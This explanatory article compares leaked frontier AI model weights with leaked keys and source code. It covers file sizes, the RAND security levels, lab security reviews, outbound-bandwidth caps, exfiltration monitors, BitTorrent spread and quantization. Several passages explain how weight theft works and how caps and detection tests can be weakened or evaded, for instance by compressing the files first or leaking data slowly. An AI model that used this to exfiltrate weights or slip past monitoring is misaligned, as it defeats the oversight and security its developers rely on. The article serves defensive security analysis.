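# How leaked AI model weights differ from leaked keys and source code

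## Keys, source code and model weights as three kinds of secret

The weights of an artificial intelligence (AI) model are the numbers it learned in training. They are stored in files and determine what the model can do. Anyone with those files and suitable computers can run the model without asking its developer. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic therefore keep the weights of their best models private and sell access over the internet. These are called closed models. Other developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A frontier model, open or closed, is about as capable as the best models of its time.

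Closed model weights could leak, as decryption keys and source code have. Engineers and lawyers have decades of experience with those leaks, and that experience is discouraging because the owner does not get a secret back once the public has it. Weights differ from keys and source code in ways that might matter. They are very large, need costly hardware to run, and lose commercial value within months. Some of these differences ought to make a leak easier to contain, and others harder. Containing a leak here means limiting how many parties hold a working copy and what they can do with it. Containment can be partial, since a developer that cannot recover every copy may still keep the number of working copies small.

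### Three examples

A key is a short secret number that software uses to decrypt data or to prove a right of access. In 2007 hobbyists published a 16-byte key for AACS, the scheme that film studios used to encrypt high-definition discs. The key is 32 characters when written out, short enough that people printed it on T-shirts. It contains no film and does nothing by itself. It was useful because it could decrypt discs already on sale, but the scheme's operators were able to stop using it on later ones.

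Source code is the text that programmers write, which a build system (the tools, libraries and settings that go with the code) turns into a working program. In September 2020, source code for Windows XP, a Microsoft operating system with tens of millions of lines of code, appeared on the internet. Millions of customers already had the finished program, but the leak let people read how it works, so attackers could look for flaws and competitors could look for ideas.

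Developers of closed frontier models seldom disclose how large those models are, but the size of Kimi K2, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in 2025, is public. It has about a trillion weights, also called parameters. At one byte each, they fill a terabyte, about sixty billion times the length of the AACS key.

Model weights are more like a finished program than the source code people often compare them to, because they work but nobody can read them. The counterpart of source code would be the training data, the training software and the staff's know-how. A thief who takes only the weights therefore gets the current model but not the means to build its successor.

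### What weights do

A language model is a neural network, which amounts to a very long chain of simple arithmetic. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers *x* by a table of weights *W* and applies a fixed function *f*. The output, *y* = *f*(*Wx*), is the next layer's input. Large models have dozens of layers, with more elaborate operations between these multiplications, and most of those operations use weights too.

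Training sets the values. The weights start out random. The training software feeds in text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software then computes a loss *L*, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that in fact came next. A probability of 0.25 gives a loss of 1.39, and a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, so better predictions mean lower loss. For each weight *w*, calculus shows how the loss would change if *w* rose slightly, and the software moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

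*w*(new) = *w*(old) − *η* × ∂*L*/∂*w*

The learning rate *η* sets the size of the step. Developers repeat this step over trillions of tokens on thousands of chips. They then adjust the same weights to teach the model to follow instructions, carry out tasks and refuse certain requests. The result is a file of numbers with no parts that a person can read, such as a line about chemistry.

Inference means running a trained model to produce output. The software that does this, called an inference engine, loads the weights into the chips' memory, turns the user's text into numbers and passes them through the model's layers. It picks a token from the resulting probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The weights stay fixed throughout and the calculation doesn't need the developer's servers, so a copy on someone else's machine works as well as the original.

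ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026) explained that whoever stole the weights could also run the model without some of its safeguards and without any oversight by the developer. The model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests would remain, because it is stored in the weights, although further training can weaken it. The thief would not get the filters that screen requests, the logs or the power to close an account, which all depend on the developer's own machines.

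The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an incident that shows why that control matters. A few contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, the string of characters that a program sends to prove that it may use an online model. The key gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, for roughly two weeks, during which the model ran without the filters that block biological requests. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes. It could do so because the model had never left its servers. If the contractors had taken the weights, Anthropic could not have cut off their access to the model.

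### From a leak to harm

A leaked secret does no damage until someone copies the file, makes it run, finds hardware for it and puts it to use. The holder may also pass it on along the way. What each step requires differs greatly between keys, source code and model weights.

| Step | AACS key | Source code of a large program | Weights of a trillion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the file | Type 32 characters | Download an archive | Transfer a terabyte or more |
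| Make it run | Enter it into decryption software | Reassemble the build system, or simply read the code | Load it into an inference engine that supports the model's design |
| Find hardware | Any home computer | An ordinary computer | Usually servers with several costly AI chips |
| Pass it on | Post it anywhere that accepts text | Upload the archive | Host or share very large files |
| Use it | Decrypt films | Look for flaws, borrow ideas, build a copy | Put the model to any task it can do |

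A company has the most control over its files before the first copy leaks. Until then, it decides who may read them and how much data may leave its systems. Afterwards, it can ask websites to delete copies and ask courts to order deletion, but this does little about a copy on a private disk.

A developer can make a leaked model harder to run by keeping its design and the developer's own inference software secret. The maintainers of public inference engines could also decline to support it. Governments have more leverage over hardware, because few companies make advanced AI chips and a modest number of cloud providers rent them out. Export controls and checks on customers can therefore reach many would-be users at once. Stopping people from passing the model on is mainly up to the sites that host large files, provided they can recognise it under another name.

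At the last step, the developer of a leaked model has almost no control. Authorities can prosecute people who commit crimes with the model, and possible victims can strengthen their defences, for instance by fixing software that the model might help attack.

These steps work as filters only when many people of ordinary means hold the file. Of ten thousand people who download a very large model, most may lack the machines to run it at a useful speed. They can still pass it on, so a shortage of hardware restricts use much more than spread. A government with its own data centres and engineers clears every step with little trouble once it has a copy.

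### Theft and leak

In a theft, one party obtains a copy without permission and may keep it private, whereas a leak makes copies available to the public. A theft can turn into a leak if the thief publishes the files or loses control of them. A leak can also happen without a break-in, as when Meta's LLaMA model spread in 2023 after the company had given researchers access to it.

A state that steals weights has several reasons to keep quiet. Publishing them would give the model to every rival. It would also alert the victim, who might then close the route the state hoped to use to steal the next model. Some uses of the model also depend on secrecy. In early December 2026 the US National Security Agency warned that leading AI companies had made undisclosed discoveries that threaten cryptographic systems. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security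 Reviews Warn*, noted that an adversary who obtained the same discoveries, by theft or by its own research, could in theory unlock large amounts of sensitive data. A spy agency with that ability would want its targets to keep using the old encryption for as long as possible. Criminals might instead sell copies of the weights or threaten to publish them, and either would make a leak more likely.

Thefts of model weights are hard to count because thieves can hide them. Somebody in another country may have stolen a model even if no matching model ever appears there. A government could use a stolen model inside its own agencies, or to speed up the training of a different one, without releasing anything outsiders would recognise.

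As of 5 December 2026, no frontier developer's flagship closed weights are publicly known to have leaked. This is good evidence that none have, since people would soon notice files that anyone can download, but it is weak evidence that none have been stolen. The known intrusions involved other things. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and obtained private information about the company's technology. The Next Web stressed that nobody took model weights in the 2026 incident with the contractors. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed a framework for AI legislation that would count the unauthorised removal of a large developer's weights as a critical safety incident, whether or not the copy spreads or hurts anyone.

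### Why weights are a target, and how well developers guard them

Model weights hold the product of a very large investment in a set of files. Building a leading model takes huge computing facilities, specialised staff and billions of dollars. Zougkalas (2026) pointed out in *Σοβαρά κενά κυβερνοασφάλειας στα μοντέλα AI των OpenAI και Anthropic* that a thief gains much of the technological value without a comparable outlay. The thief still has to pay for inference, but can choose how much to run.

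In 2024 RAND, a US nonprofit research organisation, published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which set out the scale that the industry usually uses to rate protection. The scale has five security levels, each defined by the strongest attacker that a developer could probably stop. Level 1 is enough against amateurs, level 2 against opportunistic professional hackers, and level 3 against crime syndicates and disloyal insiders. Level 4 is enough against routine operations by the most capable state agencies, and level 5 against their top-priority operations. The scale covers physical as well as digital attacks, because someone can also steal weights by walking out with a disk.

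On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported on security reviews that placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at level 3 or just below it. Faisal adds that Anthropic disputed the account, saying RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems, and that Reuters could not verify the report. Brianna Rosen, who used to work at the White House on the National Security Council and has examined the security practices of both developers, described them on the record as "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

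Anthropic's own *Risk Report* (August 2026) greatly weakens its objection. By Faisal's account, the company conceded there that its security was not good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4. It said its current safeguards do not cover sophisticated insiders, or state attackers who chain together previously unknown software flaws. It added that no frontier developer meets that bar. The exact grade is open to argument, but Anthropic does not claim it can stop a determined state.

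An essay in War on the Rocks (2025) judged it very likely that Chinese intelligence services were targeting American AI labs. The labs seem to share the worry, since Constantin (2026) reported in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that they were recruiting from the intelligence agencies. Attackers are also gaining tools. In September 2026, *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026) described an AI-assisted break-in that did no harm because it was part of a bug-hunting programme. If AI lets a modest group attack with the skill of a stronger one, a developer's level on the RAND scale will overstate its protection.

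In *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, Mehta (2026) lists the measures that Rosen recommends: cutting systems off from outside networks, tightening control of suppliers and letting fewer employees near sensitive information. Each could slow the development of new models, which gives a company in a race a reason to delay them. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thinks that the labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more". An undated summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, estimates that level 5 could take five years of research and development. On that estimate, companies will release several generations of frontier models while a capable state can probably still get through their defences.

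## How file size affects the copying of leaked weights

An intruder who gets past a developer's defences still has to move the files out, and a frontier model's weights are far larger than most things hackers steal. Their size makes the first copy harder to take but does much less to prevent further copying after a leak.

### Calculating the size

The size of a set of weights depends on how many there are and how many bits the developer uses to store each one. A byte is eight bits, so:

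bytes = parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8

A model with a trillion weights, such as Kimi K2, fills 1 terabyte (TB) at 8 bits per weight and 2 TB at 16 bits. Other developers have since published models of that size. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that the French company Mistral had put one on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, in October.

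Published file sizes fit the formula. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, has 753 billion weights. At 16 bits each, they should take up 1.506 TB, and *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* (Willison, 2026) gives the size as 1.51 TB. Z.ai released the previous version, GLM-5.1, in 16-bit and 8-bit formats, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. By the formula, the 8-bit files take up half the space, about 750 gigabytes (GB).

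The number of weights alone can be a misleading guide to file size. Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July, has 2.8 trillion weights, nearly four times as many as GLM-5.2. Yet Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, put its files at 1.56 TB, almost the same size as GLM-5.2's. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, explains that the company stores the weights in MXFP4, a format that uses 4 bits for each weight plus an 8-bit scaling factor for every group of 32. That averages 4.25 bits per weight, or 1.49 TB in all. The remaining 70 GB or so probably come from parts of the model kept at higher precision.

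Kimi K3 has 2.8 times as many weights as Kimi K2, released a year earlier, but its files are only about 1.6 times as large if K2 takes one byte per weight. In 2024, RAND expected frontier models to grow substantially and assumed that their size would make theft easier to monitor or prevent. If developers keep using fewer bits per weight, file size and the protection it provides will grow more slowly than the number of weights.

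### Transfer time

The time a file takes to cross a network follows from its size and the speed of the connection:

seconds = bytes × 8 ÷ bits per second

The table applies this to a key, a program's source code and three sets of weights. The source code has a million lines of about 40 characters each. Windows XP, with tens of millions of lines, would take up about a gigabyte.

| File | Size | At 100 Mbit/s | At 1 Gbit/s | At 10 Gbit/s |
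|---|---|---|---|---|
| AACS key | 16 bytes | Instant | Instant | Instant |
| Source code, a million lines | 40 MB | 3 seconds | 0.3 seconds | 0.03 seconds |
| A trillion weights at 8 bits | 1 TB | 22 hours | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes |
| Kimi K3 | 1.56 TB | 35 hours | 3.5 hours | 21 minutes |
| A trillion weights at 16 bits | 2 TB | 44 hours | 4.4 hours | 27 minutes |

Real transfers are somewhat slower because networks add overhead and rarely run at full speed. Many home connections send data much more slowly than they receive it. Someone who can upload at 20 Mbit/s needs 4.6 days to send 1 TB. In a data centre, where links of 10 Gbit/s or more are common, sending 1 TB is quick unless somebody has restricted the connection.

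### Limits on outbound data

In May 2025 Anthropic announced that it had begun to cap the rate at which data can leave the computing environments that hold its weights, a measure called egress bandwidth control. Because the weights are such large files, they take a long time to pass through a capped connection, and a flow large enough to carry them looks unusual, so security systems can spot it and block it. Anthropic described the controls as preliminary and expected eventually to set the limits so low that an intruder would find it very hard to get the weights out unnoticed, even after compromising much of its systems.

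If a developer limits outgoing traffic to 1 Mbit/s, transferring a terabyte of weights takes 93 days, while a million lines of source code take about five minutes and a key takes a fraction of a millisecond. The limit therefore makes weights much harder to steal but does little to protect source code or keys.

A company that sells access to a model needs an open connection to send answers to customers, but text needs little bandwidth. Each Kimi K3 token comes from a vocabulary of about 160,000, so it can be encoded in about 17.3 bits. A site that produces 100,000 tokens a second could send all its text through a connection of less than 2 Mbit/s. Images and audio need more bandwidth.

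Ryan Greenblatt took this idea further in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024). He thought that a developer's best model might generate about as many tokens over its lifetime as it has weights. For a trillion-parameter model, a trillion tokens at 17.3 bits each come to 2.2 TB, about the size of the model. The developer could reduce that total by compressing the answers. A weaker model, whose theft would matter less, would run on both sides of the limit and predict the stronger model's words, so the developer would need to send only the corrections. On an optimistic guess of 0.1 bits per token, a trillion tokens would come to 12.5 GB. An intruder who hijacked every answer the model ever gave could then copy out only about an eightieth of a 1 TB file.

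Greenblatt, who is not a security expert, gave this scheme about a 25% chance of cheaply ruling out theft by anyone who did not also beat the data centre's physical security, and gave restricting uploads about a 60% chance of being at least a useful line of defence. The main source of uncertainty was the number of tokens generated. That number has probably risen since 2024, which weakens the scheme, because AI agents now generate text for hours at a time. The scheme suits a model that the developer does not sell, such as the one Anthropic calls Model 2 and uses only internally (Zvi, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*), because a developer with no customers to answer could set a much lower limit.

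Other researchers also favour upload limits. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) ranks them among the simplest and most effective defences, though it mainly examines how a thief could weaken them by shrinking the files first. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends combining upload limits with a rule that every message leaving the server must match an incoming request.

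### What the limits do not cover

Monitoring matters as much as a cap on the outgoing data rate, because the cap only slows the copying and the developer must still find the intruder before it finishes. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, who led RAND's work on securing weights, cited an estimate that the hackers behind SolarWinds, a Russian espionage operation that began in 2019, had about 14 months of undetected access to the organisations they broke into. At 1 Mbit/s, an intruder could copy 4.6 TB in that time. To protect a 1 TB model for 14 months with a cap alone, the developer would have to hold the usable rate to about 0.2 Mbit/s.

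Monitoring has a similar weakness with small secrets. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) presents a statistical test that checks after each response whether a server is smuggling data out in its answers. The test can miss very slow leaks. Such a rate might delay the theft of a whole model, but it would not prevent the theft of short items such as passwords, keys, and some of what a thief needs to run the weights. RAND pointed out that a model's design is small enough for an engineer to memorize and take out of the company.

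A cap on network traffic does not stop someone from carrying the weights out of the building. *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* notes that weights can leave through the internet connection or through the front door on a hard drive. A pocket-sized disk can hold several terabytes. Greenblatt's stronger version of the scheme therefore includes a building with a single entrance, where guards search and scan staff on the way out.

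Employees with access to the weights are a large part of the problem. Nevo imagined a chief executive who gives 50 employees full access and is 98% sure that each one is honest. The chance that all 50 are honest is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36%, which leaves nearly a two-thirds chance of a theft. This treats the employees as independent, and 98% is only an illustration, but Nevo doubted that any chief executive could be that sure of 50 people. Requiring a second employee to approve each request, as Anthropic does, makes it harder for one person to act alone. However, Anthropic's safeguards do not cover sophisticated insiders. It adopted that exclusion in the same month it announced its bandwidth controls, and until then had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

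Weights may also be stored at sites that the developer does not run. In February 2026, Anthropic listed the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft among the places where it offered its main models. The essay *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argued that the company's promise to withstand corporate spies has to cover spies at those three firms. Each site that holds a copy needs its own limit on outgoing data, because a thief could take the weights from the site with the loosest limit.

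*警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026) reports a breach at Fireworks AI, a US company that runs models for other businesses. On 24 October 2026, intruders exploited a security incident at one of the firm's cloud suppliers to get into its development machines. They gained access to some customers' datasets and to incomplete model weights. Fireworks had detected an earlier intrusion on 6 October and was already working to contain it. The report does not explain why the weights were incomplete, so the case is not evidence that their size protected them.

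Outsiders cannot easily judge how strict the existing limits are. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report listed bandwidth controls first among ten notable security measures and said they made the theft of "multi-terabyte model weights more time-consuming and detectable", a more modest claim than the goal the company had set the year before. The August edition listed the controls again. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on that edition, says the company blacked out caveats on six of the ten measures without revealing which six.

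### How BitTorrent carries large files

Once a copy has leaked, the developer's caps no longer affect it. The speed of further copying depends on the internet connections of the people sharing it, who usually use the file-sharing protocol BitTorrent for very large files.

Someone who wants to share a file first runs a program that divides it into equal pieces. A 1 TB file divided into pieces of about 17 MB has about 60,000 of them. For each piece, the program computes a hash, a short number that changes if even one bit of the piece changes. In the original version of BitTorrent, each hash is 20 bytes, so the full list for a 1 TB file is only 1.2 MB. A downloader collects pieces from many people at once, computes the hash of each piece and discards any that doesn't match the list. Downloaders therefore don't have to trust the strangers who supply the pieces, and if one piece is damaged, they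 only have to download that 17 MB again, not the whole terabyte.

Downloaders also pass on the pieces they already have while they wait for the rest. This makes a great difference to speed. If one person sends a 1 TB file separately to a thousand others at 100 Mbit/s, the job takes two and a half years. In a swarm, as users call the group of people sharing a file, the shortest possible time is the largest of three quantities:

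*F* ÷ *s*,  *F* ÷ *d*,  *N* × *F* ÷ (*s* + *N* × *u*)

Here *F* is the size of the file in bits, *N* the number of downloaders, *s* the upload speed of the first person, *d* the download speed of the slowest downloader and *u* the average speed at which the downloaders upload. If all the speeds are 100 Mbit/s, a thousand people could in principle have the file in about 22 hours, which is as long as one person would need. If the downloaders can upload at only 20 Mbit/s, it takes 4.6 days. Real swarms are slower, partly because downloaders come and go, but adding more people barely increases the download time.

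People downloading a file through BitTorrent can finish only if every piece is available from someone connected. Suppose that everyone with a complete copy leaves, and ten people remain who each hold a random half of the file's 60,000 pieces. The chance that all ten lack a given piece is one in 1,024, so about 59 pieces are missing and nobody can finish. BitTorrent programs reduce this risk by fetching the rarest pieces first, but the reliable remedy is for some people, called seeds, to stay connected with complete copies. Many people leave once their own download is complete, and they have an extra reason to delete a file that fills most of a disk.

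The magnet link that points to a torrent is tiny, unlike the file itself. It identifies the file with a hash usually written as 40 characters, only eight more than the AACS key. It can spread in the same ways as the key, including on T-shirts, and is about as hard to suppress. But unlike the key, which worked by itself, a magnet link is useless once nobody is sharing the file.

### What it costs to keep a copy

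Large consumer hard disks cost very roughly $20 per terabyte in the mid-2020s, so enough disk space for Kimi K3 costs about $31. It would still cost less than $100 if disk prices tripled. Renting the same space from a large cloud company costs about $430 a year, at roughly $23 per terabyte per month, and the company may delete the files if it finds out what they are.

Handing out copies from a cloud account costs much more than storing one, because cloud companies charge for outgoing data. At $50 per terabyte, a thousand downloads of Kimi K3 would cost $78,000. With BitTorrent, the downloaders share the uploading, and most of them already pay a flat fee for their connection.

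### How far size limits the spread

File size reduces the number of people who hold a leaked model. Some home internet plans cap monthly data at around a terabyte, and many laptops have no room for the file. Somebody who would download 40 MB of source code out of curiosity may not set aside a disk and spend a day and a half downloading a model their computer can't run.

A leaked model can survive even if very few people hold a copy. Suppose each holder has a 10% chance of still having the file after several years, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* holders still has it is then 1 − 0.9^*n*. This is 41% for five holders, 99.5% for 50, and practically 100% for 10,000. So even if the file's size put off all but 50 of 10,000 interested people, at least one copy would almost certainly survive. In reality, holders are not independent, since court orders or a loss of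 interest could affect many at once. But people who go to the trouble of storing a terabyte or more are probably more likely than most to keep it.

A surviving copy may still be hard for others to get if it sits on a private disk and its owner never shares it. File size affects availability more than survival, but the effect is modest. One person uploading at 20 Mbit/s can send a full copy of Kimi K3 in about a week, or about fifty copies a year, and each recipient can do the same.

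File size matters very little to companies that run models as a business. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, Willison noted that seven providers were already offering it through OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models. The 1.56 TB file had evidently not delayed them, although they were using the weights openly, which a holder of leaked weights could not do.

File size gives the developer a little time at the start of a leak, which the owners of the AACS key never had. Nobody who relies on the first uploader can have a complete copy until that uploader has sent out every piece at least once. For Kimi K3, this takes 35 hours at 100 Mbit/s but only 21 minutes at 10 Gbit/s. If a network operator disconnects the uploader within that time, the downloaders are left with incomplete copies. The developer would first have to notice the leak, trace the uploader and persuade the operator,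 possibly in another country, to act. Disconnecting the uploader achieves little if the thief has already given someone else a copy on disk.

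## Shrinking weights by quantization and compression

The transfer times above apply to weights as the developer stores them. A thief, or anyone who downloads a leaked copy, can shrink the files by quantization, which means storing each weight with fewer bits. The quantized weights only approximate the originals, but the model often works almost as well.

### How quantization works

Quantization software divides the weights into blocks and rounds each block separately. Take a block of four weights, 0.31, −0.82, 0.05 and 1.20, and a format that allows only the whole numbers from −7 to 7. The software divides the largest weight, ignoring its sign, by 7. This gives the block's scale *s*, here 1.20 ÷ 7, or about 0.171. It then divides every weight *w* by the scale, rounds the answer to the nearest whole number *q*, and stores the whole numbers along with the scale. To use the model, an inference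 engine multiplies the two and gets an approximate weight *ŵ*:

*q* = round(*w* ÷ *s*),  *ŵ* = *q* × *s*

| Original weight | Divided by the scale | Stored number | Restored weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 1.81 | 2 | 0.34 |
| −0.82 | −4.78 | −5 | −0.86 |
| 0.05 | 0.29 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.20 | 7.00 | 7 | 1.20 |

No weight moves by more than half a step, which is 0.086 in this block.

Fifteen levels fit into 4 bits. Real blocks are larger than this one, commonly 32 weights. With a 16-bit scale, a block of 32 takes 32 × 4 + 16 = 144 bits, or 4.5 bits per weight. A trillion weights then take up about 563 GB, compared with 2 TB at 16 bits per weight. llama.cpp, a popular inference engine for personal computers, has a format of this type called Q4_0, which *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) describes as symmetric 4-bit rounding in groups of 32.

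Small blocks limit the error caused by unusually large weights. If the example block also contained a weight of 12, the scale would rise to 1.71, and the other four weights would round to 0, 0, 0 and 1.71. With a separate scale for each block of 32 weights, an outlier reduces the precision of only the other 31 weights in its block.

Developers can also prepare a model for rounding while they train it, a method called quantization-aware training. The software rounds the weights before the model makes each prediction, so the loss measures how well the rounded model does. A tiny change in a weight usually doesn't change its rounded value, so the calculated slope is zero and training stalls. *InfiX-V1* (2026) explains that the software avoids this problem by calculating the corrections as if rounding had not changed the weights. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3 this way for its 4-bit format.

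### Why some layers keep more bits

Kimi K3 and most other very large open-weight models are mixture-of-experts models, which use only a fraction of their weights for each token. Their layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. Kimi K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts at a time.

The experts hold most of the weights, so developers save the most space by quantizing them and can leave the rest alone. According to the survey *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking both store the experts that the router chooses from at 4 bits. Both exempt the router, the attention layers (which relate each token to earlier ones) and the tables that turn tokens into numbers and back. Errors in these parts would do more harm, because a small error in the router can send a token to the wrong expert, and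 every token passes through the attention layers whichever experts it uses.

Leaving some weights unquantized adds little to a model's size. *Hardware-Native Joint Sparse-Quantization for Trillion-Scale Mixture-of-Experts* (Lee, Lee and Alistarh, 2026) gives the size of Kimi-K2.5, a trillion-weight model that Moonshot AI published in 4-bit form, as about 595 GB. That is 32 GB more than the formula gives at 4.5 bits per weight throughout, and keeping roughly 2% of the weights at 16 bits would account for the difference.

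### Why lossless compression saves less

A zip program makes a file smaller without changing its contents. It often cuts source code to a quarter of its size or less, because code repeats the same words and patterns. Weights contain much less repetition, so they shrink less.

The usual 16-bit format, BF16, has one bit for the sign of a number, eight for its exponent (roughly, how large it is) and seven for its digits. The signs and digits are close to random, so a compressor gains almost nothing there. The exponents repeat, because most weights in a model are of similar size. When *ZipServ* (2026) examined three models, the three most common exponents covered more than 67% of the weights. The smallest average number of bits that can record such values without loss is their entropy:

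*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

where *p* is the share of the weights that have a given exponent. For the exponents this came to about 2.6 bits instead of 8. Adding the other eight bits gives 10.6, so lossless compression can shrink a 16-bit model by a factor of about 1.5 at most. *70% Size, 100% Accuracy* (2025) measured the same exponent entropy and built a working compressor that cut models to about 70% of their size. *LCT* (2026) calculated almost the same limit, 10.5 bits, for numbers that follow a bell curve.

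Compression saves less on models already stored at 8 bits. *To Compress or Not?* (2025) derives a theoretical limit of about 4.67 bits per weight, slightly more than ordinary 4-bit quantization needs. *Approaching Shannon Bound with Lossless LLM Weight Compression* (2026) estimates a much larger theoretical saving, up to tenfold across a range of models and formats. For 16-bit weights, that estimate is hard to reconcile with the other measurements, which agree closely with one another, so a factor of 1.5 is the safer figure.

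### Pruning and distillation

Pruning removes weights, usually by setting the least useful ones to zero and leaving them out of the file. Lee and colleagues dropped half of the weights in each expert and rounded the rest to 4 bits. On six tests of mostly short questions, Kimi-K2.5 kept 96.1% of its original average score, compared with 99.4% with 4-bit rounding alone. A model with 397 billion weights kept 93.7%, and one with 30 billion kept 89.3%. Pruning half the weights shrinks the file by less than half, because the file must also record which weights remain.

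Distillation trains a new, smaller model to imitate a larger one. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 800,000 training examples to teach smaller models to reason like DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights. One of these smaller models has 32 billion weights, about a twentieth as many.

*Quantitative Analysis of Performance Drop in DeepSeek Model Quantization* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2025) compares distillation and quantization of R1 on the same questions. Distillation saved more space but lost more ability. The distilled model takes up 64 GB at 16 bits per weight and averaged 79.9, while the full R1 rounded to 2.7 bits per weight takes up about 226 GB and averaged 85.0.

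Distillation also takes data and computing power for training, whereas rounding a finished model requires no training. A distilled model has its own weights, so it is a successor to the leaked model rather than a smaller copy. Small models have been improving quickly in any case. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) analysed more than 5,000 open models and found that the size needed for a given test score had fallen about tenfold in a year. Most of that drop came from better new models, so it is weak evidence of how far a holder can shrink an existing one.

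Developers sometimes combine these techniques. To fit a 74-billion-weight model into 24 GB, NVIDIA rounded the weights in the model's experts to about 2 bits each, then used distillation to recover some of the lost accuracy. *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026) calls the rounding "very aggressive and lossy by design".

### Quality at 8, 4, 3 and 2 bits

Zhao and colleagues at the telecoms company China Unicom measured how rounding affected three DeepSeek models, each with 671 billion weights. Their nine tests covered competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions, programming, and general knowledge in English and Chinese. DeepSeek released the models at 8 bits, so the 8-bit versions are the baseline. The "uneven" versions give more bits to the parts of the model that matter most. The sizes are calculated from the formula.

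| Version | Bits per weight | Size | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3 | V3, March 2025 update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 | 671 GB | 85.8 | 75.5 | 80.7 |
| 4-bit | 4.82 | 404 GB | 85.2 | 75.8 | 80.0 |
| 3-bit, standard | 3.81 | 320 GB | 84.3 | 75.1 | 79.6 |
| 3-bit, uneven | 3.59 | 301 GB | 85.5 | 75.7 | 80.5 |
| 2-bit, standard | 2.91 | 244 GB | not tested | 68.7 | 71.5 |
| 2-bit, uneven | 2.70 | 226 GB | 85.0 | not tested | not tested |

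The drop at 4 bits is under one point, and V3 scored slightly higher than the original. The models pick their words partly at random, so scores vary from run to run, and differences this small may be chance. Standard 2-bit rounding does clear damage. The uneven 2-bit file is smaller than the standard one and did far better, but Zhao and colleagues tested the two on different models, so the comparison is only suggestive. The uneven version probably did better because it kept several parts of the attention layers at 4 to 6 bits and saved space on the experts, while the standard version cut those parts to 2 bits.

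Rounding weights to 8 bits barely affects a model's scores. The 32-billion-weight distilled model averaged 79.9 at 16 bits, 79.7 at 8 bits and 80.0 at 4 bits.

Smaller or older models degrade more at 2 bits, even on short questions. In *Efficient Quantization of Mixture-of-Experts with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026), a Mixtral model averaged 72.7 on eight such tests at 16 bits, 70.9 with its experts at 3 bits and 58.7 with them at 2 bits. Giving some experts more bits than others, while keeping the average at 2, raised the 2-bit score to 62.6.

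Rounding methods are also improving. Dadgarnia, Tabesh and colleagues (2026) report in *GSQ* that simple methods long ran into an "error wall" around 3 to 4 bits. Their method learns which level to assign to each weight instead of always taking the nearest, and it beat the best earlier simple method by about four points on a 70-billion-weight model at 2 bits. They also applied it to Kimi-K2.5. Anyone who kept a leaked model's original files can round them again as better methods appear.

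### Long reasoning, coding and agents

Rounding shifts the probabilities that a model gives to possible next tokens. A small shift can change which token is chosen when two are nearly tied, but not when one is well ahead. Long answers have many more points where this can happen. Suppose, for illustration, that rounding causes an error that ruins the answer once in 10,000 tokens. A 20-token answer would then avoid such an error 99.8% of the time, but a 20,000-token chain of reasoning would avoid one only about 14% of the time. The true effect is weaker because real models correct many of their mistakes.

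Test results fit this pattern. When the March 2025 update of DeepSeek-V3 was rounded to 2.9 bits, its score on a mathematics competition for strong high-school students fell from 57.9 to 31.3. Its score on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, fell only from 89.1 to 85.6. However, its score on one Chinese knowledge test dropped by 16 points, so rounding can also sharply lower scores on short questions.

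*Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (Lian, Krichene and colleagues, 2026) compared several rounding methods on models of 4 to 30 billion weights. At 3 bits, the 4-billion-weight model's score on a similar competition fell from 76.7 to between 20 and 63, depending on the method, while its average on three sets of general questions fell by no more than 3.3 points. The 30-billion-weight model lost less on the competition, falling from 86.7 to between 63 and 83. The competition has only 30 problems, so each is worth more than three points, but the difference between the drops on hard and easy tasks is much larger.

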